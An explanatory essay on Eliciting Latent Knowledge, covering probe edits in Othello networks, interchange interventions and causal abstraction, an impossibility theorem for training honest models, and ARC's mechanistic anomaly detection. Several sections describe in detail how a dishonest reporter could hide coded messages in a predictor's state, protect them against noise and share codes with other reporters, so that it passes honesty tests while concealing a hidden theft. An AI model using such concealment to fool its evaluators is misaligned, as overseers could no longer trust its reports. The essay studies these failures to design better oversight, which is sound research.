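Some networks have a structure that researchers can edit. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The network's input was only lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares.

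To flip a disc, they adjusted the activations *x* until the probe reported the new board:

*x*′ = *x* − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the new board),

where α sets the size of each step. They then let the network compute its next layer. That layer partly restored the old board, because it also drew on unedited activations from earlier moves, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer from there to the last. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the outcome, which is that the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board and not on the real one. The same edits also worked with simple linear directions, once researchers coded the squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

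This is very close to Demski's procedure, but uses the rules of Othello instead of a person's judgement, and it shows that edits defined by a reporter can be genuine. Othello is a favourable case, though, because the researchers had the correct board for every training example, the squares are the same in every game, and the rules make clear what follows from flipping a disc. The repeated edits also show a problem with looking for the smallest change, since a network may store a fact in several places and its later computation can undo an edit to just one of them.

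Mallen and colleagues tried something similar on their "quirky" language models by reflecting the activations along a probe's direction:

*h*′ = *h* − 2⟨*h* − μ, *w*⟩ *w*.

Here *h* is the original activation, μ is the average activation in the probe's training data, and *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The formula reverses *h*'s displacement from μ along *w* and leaves everything else unchanged. Directions from a difference in means affected the models' output much more than directions from logistic regression, even though the logistic regression probes were slightly more accurate. So a probe can read a fact accurately from a direction that the model hardly uses, and editing along that direction then changes the probe's answer but little of the later computation. Edits to early layers left the output no better than guessing, whichever probe defined them, probably because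 they created activations unlike those the model normally has.

### A reporter that reads the edit as a message

In ARC's other counterexample, edits change the reporter's answers without changing anything the predictor represents about the vault. The reporter checks one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If the signal looks altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of an edit, such as "the diamond is gone but the video is unchanged". It then simulates a person who watches the video knowing this, and gives the answers the tester expects.

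Outside the test, the reporter is an ordinary human simulator. When the vault's AI actually hides a theft, nobody has altered the signal, so the reporter reports that the diamond is safe. Demski had found the same flaw himself. He described a reporter that mostly ignores the predictor but uses one section of it for notes about the edits people have requested.

The smallest-change rule makes this worse. Suppose people choose from 1,000 possible edits. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 patterns, enough to give each edit its own pattern and keep one for "no edit". A real edit might have to move the diamond and the thief, then put something in front of the camera that keeps every frame the same. If this means changing 300 variables, the search will choose the signal instead, because it changes at most ten. Signaling one of a million possible edits would take only 20 variables. And if the rule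 counts how many variables change, a single change can be enough, because the reporter could monitor 1,000 variables and take a change in the *k*th to mean edit *k*.

Real edits can be small. If a predictor stored its facts as sentences, adding just the word "not" might remove the diamond. ARC used this example against a different proposal, by Sam Marks, which would penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little. But one plausible predictor that needs large edits is enough for a counterexample, and the length of the message does not grow with the predictor.

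The direct translator ignores the signal, so only a real edit will change its answer. If the real edit works, both reporters give plausible answers and neither receives a penalty. The choice then depends on other factors, such as complexity or computing time, which may favour the simulator. If the loss also includes a term for the size of the edit, the signal reader scores better than the translator.

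Letting the person watch the recomputed video would help with some edits. If they ask for a sleeping guard and only the signal changes, the reporter will say that the guard is asleep while the video shows the guard awake. A more careful dishonest reporter could avoid this by responding to the signal only for edits that should leave the video unchanged, and relying on a change to the video for all others. In a hidden theft, the case that matters most for ELK, the person could not catch the reporter by watching the video.

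Some evidence suggests that networks can learn to recognise and decode edits. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven language models to detect when researchers had added a vector for some concept, such as "London", to their activations. The models were trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 new ones. The best model detected 95.5% of the edits and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms on unedited inputs, although the weakest detected only 43.3%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), open-weight models detected added vectors at moderate rates, also without false alarms. The researchers traced this to features just after the edit that respond to disturbances in many directions. These features switch off later ones that by default make the model deny that anything has happened. Models that had only been pretrained lacked this mechanism.

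These models were reporting on their own activations, whereas ARC's reporter reads those of a predictor. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa built the vectors in other ways, one model detected 64–96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9% of the others. This limit would not protect Demski's test, since the reporter would train on the same edits the test uses. More encouragingly, the models did not use what they detected. After the training, vectors that pushed them towards wrong answers succeeded more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points. A signal reader has to base its answers on what it detects. These models were not trained to do that, but Demski's penalty would reward it.

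### Trying to remove the message

Demski noticed that the dishonest reporter would read the same place every time to find out about the edit, while an honest reporter would read different parts of the predictor for different questions. He asked whether this difference could be used to repair the proposal, for instance by penalising reporters that keep reading the same place.

However, a reporter could spread the message through the whole state, or choose its location according to some other feature of the case. Spreading it could make the edit larger than a real one: if each of 100 questions needed its own copy of a ten-bit message, the edit could require 1,000 changes, compared with 300 in the example of a real edit. But in a predictor where real edits need 10,000 changes, spreading the message would still require fewer.

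Among the language models that learned to detect edits, Fonseca Rivera and Africa examined one most closely. Disabling small groups of its attention heads (the components that move information between words) barely affected detection. The disturbance caused by an edit turned gradually, over 13 layers, towards one direction shared by all the concepts. A penalty on reading a particular component would therefore have had no obvious target, but somebody who knew about the shared direction could have monitored it at the last layer.

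**Adding noise.** Another idea is to scramble the message by adding small random changes to the predictor after the edit. One would do this many times and compare how often the reporter's answers change with how often they change in the same test on unedited cases. A reporter that relies on a fragile message should change its answers unusually often after an edit.

But the dishonest reporter can protect its message from noise by repeating it. Suppose the noise flips each variable with a probability of 10%. A ten-bit message stays intact 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. If the reporter stores each bit nine times and takes the majority value, the whole message can be recovered about 99% of the time, and the edit still changes at most 90 variables. Noise may even harm the direct translator more, because its answers depend on the disturbed state. The dishonest reporter could include a description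 of the original situation in its message and ignore the disturbance.

**Noise with a limit on changes.** The spare copies make the edit larger, so one could combine noise with a penalty on the number of variables that change. This works only if

changes in a real edit < changes in a message that survives the noise.

A limit of 50 changes would rule out the 90-variable message while still allowing real edits in a predictor where they take 20 changes. If a real edit takes 300, any limit high enough for the translator to pass also allows the message. So the repair depends on the predictor having the kind of local structure that is missing in ARC's first counterexample.

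A low weight on the size of edits also causes trouble. If the reporter makes its own edits, a human simulator can respond to "What if a thief had taken the diamond?" by changing the video until it plainly shows a theft. An ordinary simulation of a viewer then gives the expected answers. Raising the weight discourages such large, visible edits but favors a short message. The person can rule out visible edits by requiring the video to stay the same, but the simulator can still use the message.

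**Reporters that check each other.** If one reporter makes the edit and an independently trained one answers the questions, the second may not know the first one's code. Suppose training pairs reporters at random, and that every dishonest reporter writes messages instead of making real edits. A pair passes only if both are honest, or if both are dishonest and share a code. The test cannot show which member of a failed pair is to blame, so both receive the penalty. With 10% honest reporters, the failure rates are:

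| | Honest reporters | Dishonest reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Every dishonest reporter has its own code | 90% | 100% |
| All dishonest reporters share a code | 90% | 10% |

Training slightly favours honesty if the reporters use separate codes, but strongly favours dishonesty if they share one, because honest reporters are in the minority. Reporters trained in similar ways on the same predictor could well arrive at similar codes, and a capable one might learn to decode another's. The Alignment Research Center raised a related objection to selecting reporters that agree with each other. Agreement helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and obtaining even one would solve most of the problem. If training tends to produce a particular kind of human simulator, reporters of that kind will also have the most partners to agree with.

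The last repair puts a compressor between the two reporters. One reporter edits the full state, the compressor reduces it to what is needed for answering questions, and the other reporter receives only that summary. The compressor should drop any message unrelated to the vault, so the second reporter receives no sign that the state was edited.

This makes messages harder to pass, but the test again doesn't show which reporter is at fault, so the penalty has to apply to both jointly. Joint training amounts to training one system that benefits from getting a message through. The editing reporter could hide the message in details that the compressor has to keep, such as the thief's exact position. Another risk is that the compressor finds the shortest summary by simulating a person.

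Information security researchers have long studied how messages can be hidden in apparently normal data, so their methods may help to detect them. Developers could also train another model to look for messages, or build the predictor with fewer places to hide them. Alternatively, they could define the edit without the reporter's answers, by copying values that the predictor has computed for another input, as researchers do in interchange interventions.

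## Matching a network to a causal model by swapping internal states

In an interchange intervention, researchers copy part of a network's state from its run on one input into its run on another, then compare the output with the prediction of a simple, human-readable model.

The method rests on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many other ways of studying networks in the same terms, including sparse autoencoders and activation steering. Unlike Demski's proposal, swapping has been tested many times on real networks.

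### Copying one value from another run

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that correctly adds three numbers. One hypothesis about how it does this is that it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum *S*, then adds the third. Suppose researchers suspect that a hidden state *L* stores *S*. They can test this as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. It outputs 9.
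2. Run it on a source input, [4, 5, 6], and record the value of *L*.
3. Run it on the base input again, replace *L* with the recorded value, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same change in the causal model. The base has *S* = 4 and the source has *S* = 9, so the model now predicts 9 + 5 = 14.

An output of 14 is evidence that *L* stores *S*. If *L* stored the sum of the last two numbers instead, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. One match could be luck, so researchers try many pairs of inputs and calculate

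interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the causal model's / all swaps tried.

A network can answer every question correctly and still score badly. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

*h*₁ = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q*

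*h*₂ = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*

answer "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 > 0.

This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The hypothesis is that *h*₁ stands for *p* and *h*₂ for *q*. If the base is "*p* false, *q* true", copying in *h*₁ from the source "*p* true, *q* false" should make both variables count as true, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the accuracy is 81.25%. The swap in this example also puts the network in a state that no input could produce, a problem that Demski's direct edits share.

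### Training a network to pass

The same comparison can serve as a training loss. In interchange intervention training, researchers decide in advance which part of the network should hold each variable *V* of the causal model, then minimise

Σ over bases *b* and sources *s* of Loss(causal model's output on *b* with *V* from *s*, network's output on *b* with the matching part of its state from *s*).

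Gradient descent works through both runs, so it can adjust the weights that produced the copied value as well as those that used it. One update brought the "*p* and *q*" network to 100%. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

The method was tested on a puzzle made of four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test set contained combinations missing from training, so a network that had only memorised cases would fail.

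| Training method | Correct answers on new combinations | Interchange intervention accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Also predicting each digit from its part of the state | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Extra examples made by swapping parts of the images | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange training and predicting each digit | 96.01% | 96.64% |

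The second row matters for ELK because predicting each digit resembles training a probe and the network together. The network had the digits available in its state but did not learn to use them in the intended way. Swaps did not always fix this. When Geiger and colleagues allowed them only between matching grid positions, accuracy on new combinations fell to 0.09%.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge how two sentences are logically related. When trained with extra examples built from the causal model, BERT gave perfect answers but had very low interchange intervention accuracy. With interchange training, it reached nearly 100% on both measures. Swapping internal states can therefore distinguish networks that give the same answers.

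One could try to build ARC's predictor this way, to keep the diamond's location in a known place where a local reporter could read it. But the loss requires the correct output after every swap. Here that output is a video, and people can supply the correct one only for events they understand. They would also have to choose where in the network each variable should be stored. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for patients with diabetes, notes that different choices can give different results.

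### Learning which directions carry a variable

For a network that already exists, the main difficulty is finding the variable. It may not occupy neurons of its own, since one neuron can contribute to several concepts. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this with another network that computes "*p* and *q*", whose two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

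*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

answer "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8 > 0.

If we copy *h*₁ from the "both true" case into the "*p* false, *q* true" case, the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and answers "false", although both variables should now be true. If we first rotate the pair back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly *p* and *q*, and every swap works.

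Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent. It leaves the network's weights alone and trains a rotation *R* so that swaps in the rotated coordinates have the effects the causal model predicts. If *P* keeps the coordinates assigned to a variable and sets the rest to zero, the swapped state is

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹[*R* *h*(base) − *P* *R* *h*(base) + *P* *R* *h*(source)].

In the original method, someone must choose how many coordinates to assign to each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

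Geiger and colleagues first applied the search to a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The search found directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. It also reached 100% on a language model that predicts whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

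The two perfect scores meant different things. The equality directions could not be broken down into information about the separate objects, so the network had computed the relation. The entailment directions could be broken down into the identities of the two words, and the network worked out the relation between them later. A reporter that found these directions could be right about entailment every time, but only by working out that relation itself.

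### A map that can match any algorithm

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map from the network's state to the new coordinates can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
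2. Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
3. From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task passes every swap test on any such network, provided the swapped values come from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, randomly initialised transformers satisfy the second assumption with probability one. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that real language models can produce essentially all outputs.

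The proof constructs the map so that every coordinate contains a complete code for the input. This is possible because inputs can produce only countably many states, so a single real number can identify any one of them. After a swap, one coordinate contains the code for the source and the others contain the code for the base. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the proof can assign it any state. It assigns one that makes the network's output match what the algorithm would output after the swap.

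In the addition example, the swapped coordinate identifies [4, 5, 6] and the rest identify [1, 3, 5]. The inverse map looks up the causal model's answer, 14, and returns a state from which the network outputs 14, even if the network never computed 4 + 5. For the hypothesis that the network adds the last two numbers first, another map of the same kind would return a state from which the network outputs 12. The test can no longer distinguish the hypotheses, because the map performs whatever calculation the hypothesis requires.

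### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations gave much lower accuracy at the third layer than at the first, which would normally suggest that the equalities were easier to find in the earlier layer. With the more flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. These maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

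They then used Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times. Of the four model sizes tested, only the larger two, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But the flexible maps matched the causal model perfectly on untrained versions of all four. The theorem doesn't guarantee these results, because untrained models can't do the task and so violate its fifth assumption.

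For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to answer correctly around step 3,000. The results for rotations followed the model's ability more closely.

The clearest experiment started from networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. Two formulas always give the same result:

(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C).

Here each letter stands for whether one pair of objects is equal. Sutter and colleagues used interchange training to make a network follow the first formula, with its intermediate values in the second layer. In that layer, rotations matched the first formula perfectly but scored only about 75% for the second. With flexible maps, the difference between the formulas almost disappeared. When they trained a network on the second formula, flexible maps again fitted both.

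Flexible maps stayed near 50%, however, on the hypothesis that the network copies the first of the paired objects before doing anything else. A map trained on only 1,000 examples could exceed 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not exceed 55% even on its own training data. The researchers concluded that their maps were probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

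### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

One response is to go back to simple maps. One argument for this is that, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust rotations more because the rotations' scores followed Pythia's ability, but they could not justify this formally. A rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even the rotation had learned some of the task.

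Another response is to test on new inputs, and there is direct evidence that this helps. The original Pythia tests used new sentences but allowed names from training to recur. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, flexible maps still worked perfectly and rotations did reasonably well. A map that encodes whole inputs works only if it was built for those inputs, so it should fail this kind of test. Unfortunately, the new inputs that matter most for ELK are those where nobody knows the right answer.

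*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network's agreement with an algorithm under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables also requires assigning separate parts of the state to separate variables. The 2025 theorem already includes such an assignment, but the flexible map can put a copy of everything in each part.

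### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) weakened the case for simple maps in *Parasite Features*. They showed that a linear map can pass the swapping test by combining two directions that are unrelated in the network, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output.

Their main example is an absurd rule of grammar, that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Suppose a language model's state contains a number *g* for gender, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a number *n* for grammatical number, where a negative value leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". Both subjects are singular, so both have *n* = −1. Now choose the coordinates

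*u* = *g*

*w* = *n* − *g*.

If we copy *u* from "woman" into "man", the map keeps *w* at 0 and sets *g* to 1, so converting back gives *n* = *w* + *g* = 1, and the verb changes to "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because of the map.

A rotation has less freedom here because it has to read and write along the same direction. In this example, it can move *n* from −1 to at most 0, the boundary between "is" and "are". If *g* were −3 and 3, a rotation could move *n* to 2. Sutter and colleagues accordingly prove their result for linear maps when the two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart, and a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

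They found the effect in Pythia with one billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They also found it when testing a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

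To check whether the model used those two dimensions, Sutter and colleagues removed them from its state. Accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model did not need the original two, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The same kind of map could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no correct method of addition would do. These results do not rule out a carry variable in Llama, since it could store one in a non-linear form.

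An earlier dispute concerned a narrower case, where the first direction has no effect on the output. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues called the resulting matches illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions does not make a match false. The newer examples are harder to defend this way, because gender and verb number are unrelated regardless of how the network stores them.

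Another concern is that a swap can produce states the network never normally reaches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases from those that activate hidden pathways. Checking for unfamiliar states would catch some false matches, but false matches can also arise from states that the network reaches with other inputs.

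### A false match in the vault

Demski's requirement that editing and then translating should give the same result as translating and then editing is a form of causal abstraction. The translation serves as the map, and the person's beliefs about the vault serve as the causal model. A map that passes every swap test may therefore itself be doing the causal model's computation.

Suppose the causal model predicts the video from the opening footage and the actions, with a variable for where the diamond is. An unrestricted map can encode those inputs in every coordinate. It reads the diamond's location by decoding the inputs and computing what the person's causal model implies. After a swap, it can identify the edit from the mixture of codes, just as the dishonest reporter in Demski's test does from the altered signal. It then computes what the person expects to see and chooses a state that produces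 that video. The map passes the test while reporting human beliefs, so it is a kind of human simulator.

A linear map could fail in a less extreme way, by combining a direction for "a viewer would notice a theft" with one that controls whether the picture contains a diamond. Copying the combined variable from an obvious theft into a quiet night would remove the diamond from the video, as expected. But if the vault's AI hid a theft, the first direction would not register it.

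The comparison with reporters is limited, though, because the theorem assumes that the causal model and the network agree on every ordinary input, but ARC's predictor is useful because it forecasts things people get wrong. The theorem could apply to the training distribution, but not to cases of tampering where the person's model predicts the wrong video. It also covers only deterministic algorithms, and ARC's predictor works with probabilities.

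The map in the theorem can both read and write states. An ordinary reporter only reads them, so it cannot choose a state that gives the expected output. Demski's version is closer to the theorem because his reporter also edits states.

Interchange intervention accuracy also compares outputs, while Demski's test compares answers to questions. If a screen hides the pedestal, removing the diamond should leave the video unchanged, so a swap that changes nothing gets a perfect score. Swaps are informative only when the diamond's location affects the footage, for instance because somebody later opens the vault.

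In such cases they can provide evidence that a probe's accuracy does not. A viewer's belief is a consequence of the video, so copying a genuine representation of that belief should leave the video unchanged, while moving the diamond should change the video. This helps only if the map cannot create the missing connection. A strict enough limit on the map's complexity would exclude the one in the 2025 theorem but, like ARC's complexity penalty, could also work against honest translation.

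## A general impossibility theorem and ARC's change of method

Each of ARC's counterexamples defeats one proposal, so a better penalty might still work. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a more general result about training honest models, though it covers fewer methods than their paper's title suggests. By then ARC had long ago moved away from penalties, for a different reason. It was trying to define what it means for a predictor to make a forecast for the usual reason.

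### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net that also contains the AI's decision and a utility. Here the decision *D* is the AI's answer, and the utility *U* is the score that training is meant to raise. The arrows into *D* come from whatever the AI can observe when it answers. They represent a change in circumstances, such as a jammed wind gauge at a weather station, by replacing the probabilities of the affected variables. An agent is a rule that gives a way of answering in every set of circumstances, and it is robustly capable if its answers get the highest expected score in all of them.

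For a question about a variable *Y*,

honest answer = the *y* that maximises P(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes),

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. A truthful answer is the actual value of *Y*. The two can differ, as when a football referee follows linesmen who are right 99% of the time and this time are wrong. A referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct report, is also honest but not truthful.

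These differences disappear for an agent that observes enough to settle the question and models the world well enough to use what it observes. Its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. But somebody has to decide which answers are true, so the diagram includes an evaluator, *E*. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. The evaluation simulator is the agent that always gives that best guess.

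### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

One of the two main theorems is that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

Suppose the engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect misses 80% of bugs of a certain kind. On code with such a bug, the answer "correct" scores 0.8 on average and "incorrect" scores 0.2, so an agent that maximises its score will say "correct" even though it has recognised the bug. If the engineer missed only a random 20% of these bugs, "incorrect" would score best and the mistakes would do no harm.

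The theorem counts an agent as honest only if it answers every question honestly, so a single kind of learnable mistake is enough to make an agent dishonest. It also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its score, which would not hold in the vault once those answers decide which plan goes ahead.

With a penalty, training no longer maximises only agreement with the evaluator, so it can select an honest reporter with a low enough penalty even when some labels are wrong.

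### When the evaluator makes none

The other theorem is closer to the original problem. Suppose the engineer labels every training example correctly but would misjudge some code outside the training set.

| Code | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works (in training) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug (in training) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
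| Subtle bug (not in training) | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The proof compares two ways of scoring answers, one that rewards the answer most likely to be true and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same answers maximise both scores there. An agent that maximises agreement with the evaluator both in and outside training therefore does as well in training as any honest agent, by either score. A strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce this agent, which will give the wrong answer about the subtle bug.

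The premise already contains much of this conclusion. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The proof adds that if the evaluator would misjudge some cases, the evaluation simulator is always among the candidates, however careful the labelling. Gradient descent might in practice favour the honest agent for reasons nobody has worked out. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not estimate how often training would go wrong.

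Economists know how to make honesty the best strategy, but their solution doesn't carry over to ELK. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object. In ELK, people want honest answers to questions where no reward will follow, so training has to produce an agent that stays honest without one.

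### How far the theorem reaches

If a penalty does its job, training is no longer indifferent between equally capable agents and the second theorem does not apply.

Friedl and colleagues also summarise their result as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour. Whether this summary matches the theorem depends on what counts as behaviour. Answers to the labelled training questions cannot distinguish the honest agent from the simulator. But ARC's consistency checks, coherence searches and betting penalties can also use questions that nobody can label. The two agents may answer those questions differently, so these methods may favour one over the other even though they depend only on answers.

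Penalties on complexity, computing time and downstream variables depend on the model's internals. The theorem defines an agent as a rule that assigns answers to circumstances, and such a rule has no length or running time to measure. In the theorem's setting, these penalties could appear only as an unexplained preference in the training algorithm. Friedl and colleagues prove nothing about such preferences, and they suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work.

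Demski's editing test is a mixed case, since it changes the predictor's state but judges the reporter by its answers. One can treat the edited states as extra training cases, with the person who requested each edit as a reliable evaluator. If nothing else distinguishes the reporters, the theorem applies again, and the test can't rule out a simulator that answers as this better-informed evaluator would, which is what the reporter that reads the edit as a message does.

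A penalty can fall outside the theorem and still fail. In several of ARC's counterexamples, training favors the dishonest reporter over the honest one because the dishonest one is simpler, stops computing earlier, or needs a smaller edit. Each of these results depends on a particular kind of predictor, and no general proof covers them all.

The theorem also assumes that the AI and the people share variables. This strengthens the impossibility result in one way, because honesty is not guaranteed even when nothing needs translating. But it also removes the problem of translating between the AI's variables and people's, which is why many penalties fail. If the predictor had a variable for "the diamond is in the vault", an honest reporter could look it up, and a penalty on complexity might well select that reporter. Without shared variables, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge, it may not even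 be clear what an honest answer would be.

### Asking why the answers fit together

In 2022, ARC shifted almost entirely to an idea from the end of its original report, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. Christiano reported this change in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both reporters' answers will usually fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because it reports what the predictor represents, and the predictor represents the diamond as an object that stays put. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a consistent story that accounts for the video. If researchers could trace why the answers were consistent, they could tell the two reporters apart even when their answers were the same.

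The crudest way to show that the answers are consistent is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check them. Sometimes a much shorter argument is enough. For example, if one neuron represents the diamond being present at ten minutes and another represents it being present at eleven, a strong connection between them explains most of the consistency. Christiano and colleagues considered preferring reporters whose consistency had a simple explanation, or one that depended on the predictor and not on the reporter. They also considered treating consistency as evidence, by comparing how likely a given explanation is for a correct translator and for a random reporter. A human simulator's consistency would then count for little, because its search for consistent stories already explains it. They acknowledged that they could not yet say what counted as a "reason" for consistency.

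Commenting on the change, Christiano said that approaches based on regularization are "more reliant on some contingency". A complexity penalty works if the honest translation happens to be shorter than the human's model, and a local reporter works if the predictor happens to keep each fact in a fixed place. To give a counterexample, one only has to describe a predictor for which the relevant condition fails. He described the earlier proposals as simple options that avoided hard philosophical problems. ARC had now given up on those proposals and was trying to directly define the distinction it cared about.

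### Flagging an unusual cause

The resulting method, mechanistic anomaly detection, starts from training cases where the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and looks for an explanation of why the predictor predicts it will appear safe. It then checks whether the same explanation applies to a new case where the diamond appears safe.

Suppose the explanation is that the camera picks up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that barely changes. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but now because the thief chose a fake that reflects light the same way. ARC argues that even a perfect replica would count as anomalous. The usual explanation is that small disturbances leave the atoms in place, whereas here somebody engineered a huge disturbance to leave no trace.

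ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simpler case. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%. The scientists who read the sensors cannot see the grid, but they suspect that some object travels between A and B.

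Their predictor fills a grid at random and applies the rules of the game. A first explanation treats all cells as independent, and so predicts no connection between the sensors. A better one adds that the five live cells of a glider, a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, sometimes appear by chance. If nothing gets in its way, the glider passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, still too low but 40 times the rate for independent sensors. One can then classify a new case by checking whether a glider appeared and had a clear path, without the scientists ever having labeled any gliders.

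A real explanation would include many mechanisms, some of them bad. ARC therefore assumes an upper limit ε on the share of training cases that come from bad mechanisms. If mechanism *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ, a set of mechanisms is "plausibly good" when

sum of *p*ₖ over the set ≥ (1 − ε) × sum of *p*ₖ over all mechanisms.

A new case is suspicious if some plausibly good set fails to explain it. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 95% of cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9% because a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because a faulty camera repeated an old picture. With ε at 0.5%, a set that leaves out the faulty camera is still plausibly good because it explains 99.9% of the cases, so a new case where the camera is faulty is suspicious. A set that leaves out the guard explains only 95.1%, which is too little, so a new case where the guard stops a thief passes.

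### Good outcomes with unusual causes

The same figures show the main weakness of this method. If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.3% of the training cases, one could leave those cases out too, and every successful defence would look as suspicious as tampering. The detector would also flag an AI that protected the diamond in a clever new way. ARC accepted that a detector like this could be useful but would not solve ELK, because people want to know whether the diamond is there, not just whether something unusual happened.

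Its proposed remedy uses two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, their readings agree because the diamond is safe. For a new case, one looks for an explanation that accounts for the agreement in training and for each new reading separately, but not for why the new readings agree. If a guard stopped a thief, no such explanation should exist, because accounting for the camera's reading means establishing that the diamond is safe, which already explains the agreement. If a thief tampered with both sensors, one can account for each reading without explaining why they agree. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

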